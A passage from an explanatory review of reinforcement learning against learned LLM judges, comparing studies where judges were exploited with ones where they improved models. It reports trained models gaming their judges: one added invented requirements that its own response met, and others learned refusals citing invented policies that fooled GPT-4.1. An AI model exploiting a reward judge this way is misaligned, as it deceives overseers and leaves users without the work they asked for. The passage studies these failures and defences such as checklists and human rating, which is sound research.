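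In a variant where the judge compared two responses, the trained model learned to add requirements to the user's request, choosing ones that its own response met and the other response might not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own requirements. The trained model scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the difficult prompts, almost level with o3 on both.

All the small judges in the table could be exploited, but they differed in whether the responses that exploited them also worked on the reference judge. Judges trained to imitate the reference judge's reasoning probably acquired some of its weaknesses, so responses that exploited them could also exploit it. Judges trained only by reinforcement learning were not exposed to that reasoning, and responses that exploited them did not work on the reference judge. If this explanation is right, the rising scores in the last two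 rows of the table largely reflect shared weaknesses. Some of the slow early rise may reflect better responses, but the study has no human ratings to show how much.

A model in training can find shortcuts beyond those already seen in proof grading, so a test on existing responses may miss the ones that matter. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies which known flaws a model exploits when it trains against a judge, so that developers can screen judges before training.

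### Judges that did improve other models

In other experiments, training against a learned judge led to real improvement. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) used the J1 method to train a 32-billion-parameter judge for a 1.7-billion-parameter solver. They sampled 16 answers per problem from the solver before its training, and gpt-oss-120b labelled each one right or wrong. The judge was trained on a balanced set of 18,774 of these answers.

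The solver then trained on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers are hard for a rule-based program to check. Its only reward was the score from the judge, which did not have access to the known answers. The next table shows the solver's average score on five mathematics competitions, where its final answers could be compared with the correct ones.

| Source of reward | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
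| None (before training) | 35.2 |
| Best reward model without reasoning | 36.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to judge | 35.7 |
| A copy of the untrained solver, prompted to judge | 38.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted to judge | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted to judge | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained to judge | 43.4 |

This gain can't come from persuading a judge, because a refusal or an invented policy would score no points on a competition problem. Most of the gain came from using a capable reasoning model as the judge. Training that judge added only 1.5 points, which could partly be chance, since such competitions have few problems. Aggarwal and colleagues report that judges trained on the solver's own answers helped more than judges trained on other models' answers.

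The judge was also a better source of reward than a rule-based program with the known answers. Training with the program's rewards on the same 3,000 problems led to an average score of only 35.7%, because the program often failed to recognise a correct expression written in a different form. Training with its rewards on problems whose answers are easy to check led to an average of 39.6%.

The same paper's evidence on open-ended tasks is weaker. The solver trained on 1,000 WildChat prompts, and a copy of the untrained model judged its answers. In its reasoning mode, its length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate rose from 37.5% to 43.9%, and its creative-writing win rate rose from 6.9% to 14.7%. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 chose the winners, the refusing model had fooled GPT-4.1, and no human readers checked the result.

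### Breaking a request into checks

A judge may be more dependable if it answers several narrow questions instead of giving one overall score. *Soft-SVeRL* tested this with a separate judge before having a model judge itself. DeepSeek-R1 turned each request into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and the judge answered them one at a time. The reward is the share of checklist items that the response passes. For example, if a user asks for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", a response that meets two of the three requirements earns 2/3.

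Averaging reduces the effect of random mistakes. A single yes-or-no judgement has a variance of at most 1/4. If the judge's mistakes on different items are independent, the variance of an average over K items is at most 1/(4K), or about 0.04 for six items. The drawback is partial credit, since a response that fails one of six requirements earns 5/6 even though the user may consider it useless.

The researchers chose requests that a program could also check, such as limits on length or required keywords. They used the program to measure the result, not to train the model. On IFEval, a test of such instructions, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 73.9% to 84.2% with gpt-oss-20b as the judge and to 85.0% with gpt-oss-120b. A model trained on the program's results instead reached 88.9%.

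Checklists helped most with the weaker judge, gpt-oss-20b. When it judged whole responses instead, the trained model reached only 80.8%. With gpt-oss-120b, judging whole responses worked slightly better than using checklists, at 85.6%. Measured against the program's verdicts, gpt-oss-20b's balanced accuracy was about 57% on whole responses and 80% on single items. The 57% figure understates its skill, because it may reject a whole response for a good reason that the program doesn't check. For example, a response to a request for two science fiction books could pass the program's checks even if the books belong to another genre.

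The results also depended on the quality of the checklist. In shorter runs with gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the trained model reached 75.1% with checklists it had written before training, 82.4% with DeepSeek-R1's and 85.9% with the true list of requirements. When the untrained model judged with DeepSeek-R1's checklists, training brought no improvement.

### What made the difference

The successful experiments could measure real performance at the end, using competition answers or the IFEval program. These checks don't stop a model from exploiting its judge, but they show when it has. In the Meta and Yale study, the final measure was another judge with similar weaknesses, so the reward and the evaluation could both rise while the responses became useless. The researchers discovered this only by reading the responses.

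A checklist limits what a model can gain from a single trick, provided that each item asks about something definite. For example, a refusal that invents a policy should still fail a check for three bullet points. The 14B judge in the Meta and Yale study read written criteria but gave one overall score, and the criteria didn't protect it from such refusals. However, the two studies used different tasks and judges, so they don't prove that separate checks would have prevented the refusals. A good story is also hard to reduce to yes-or-no questions, and *Soft-SVeRL* acknowledges this limit for more subjective tasks.

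Updating the judge during training can also help, because a model's mistakes change as it learns. When the model in *Soft-SVeRL* judged itself without safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. With safeguards that included continued training on its judgements of its latest responses, the score rose to 77.0%. That run lasted only 100 steps, so it doesn't show that the safeguards would work for 400. The test also has only 541 prompts, too few to show how much each safeguard contributed. But Aggarwal and colleagues got a gain without updating their judge, which they had trained on the solver's starting answers.

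Differences in model size and amount of training could also explain much of the contrast. Aggarwal and colleagues' best judge was almost 20 times the size of the solver, whereas the Llama model that learned to refuse was twice the size of its judge. Aggarwal and colleagues' solver made at most 256,000 attempts, and Yin and colleagues' models made about 61,000. The models in the Meta and Yale study produced at least 1.2 million responses, and the sudden rise in scores came more than halfway through training. Models trained for longer against the other judges might have learned similar tricks.

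Liu and colleagues propose training judges on manipulative responses, updating the judges' instructions and combining several judges. Combining judges might not have stopped the refusals, because the same tactic worked on both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. For open-ended work, the closest substitute for an answer key is to have people rate the trained model's responses without seeing the judge's scores. Human raters would have caught the refusals at once, but they might still miss bad advice written in confident, agreeable prose.
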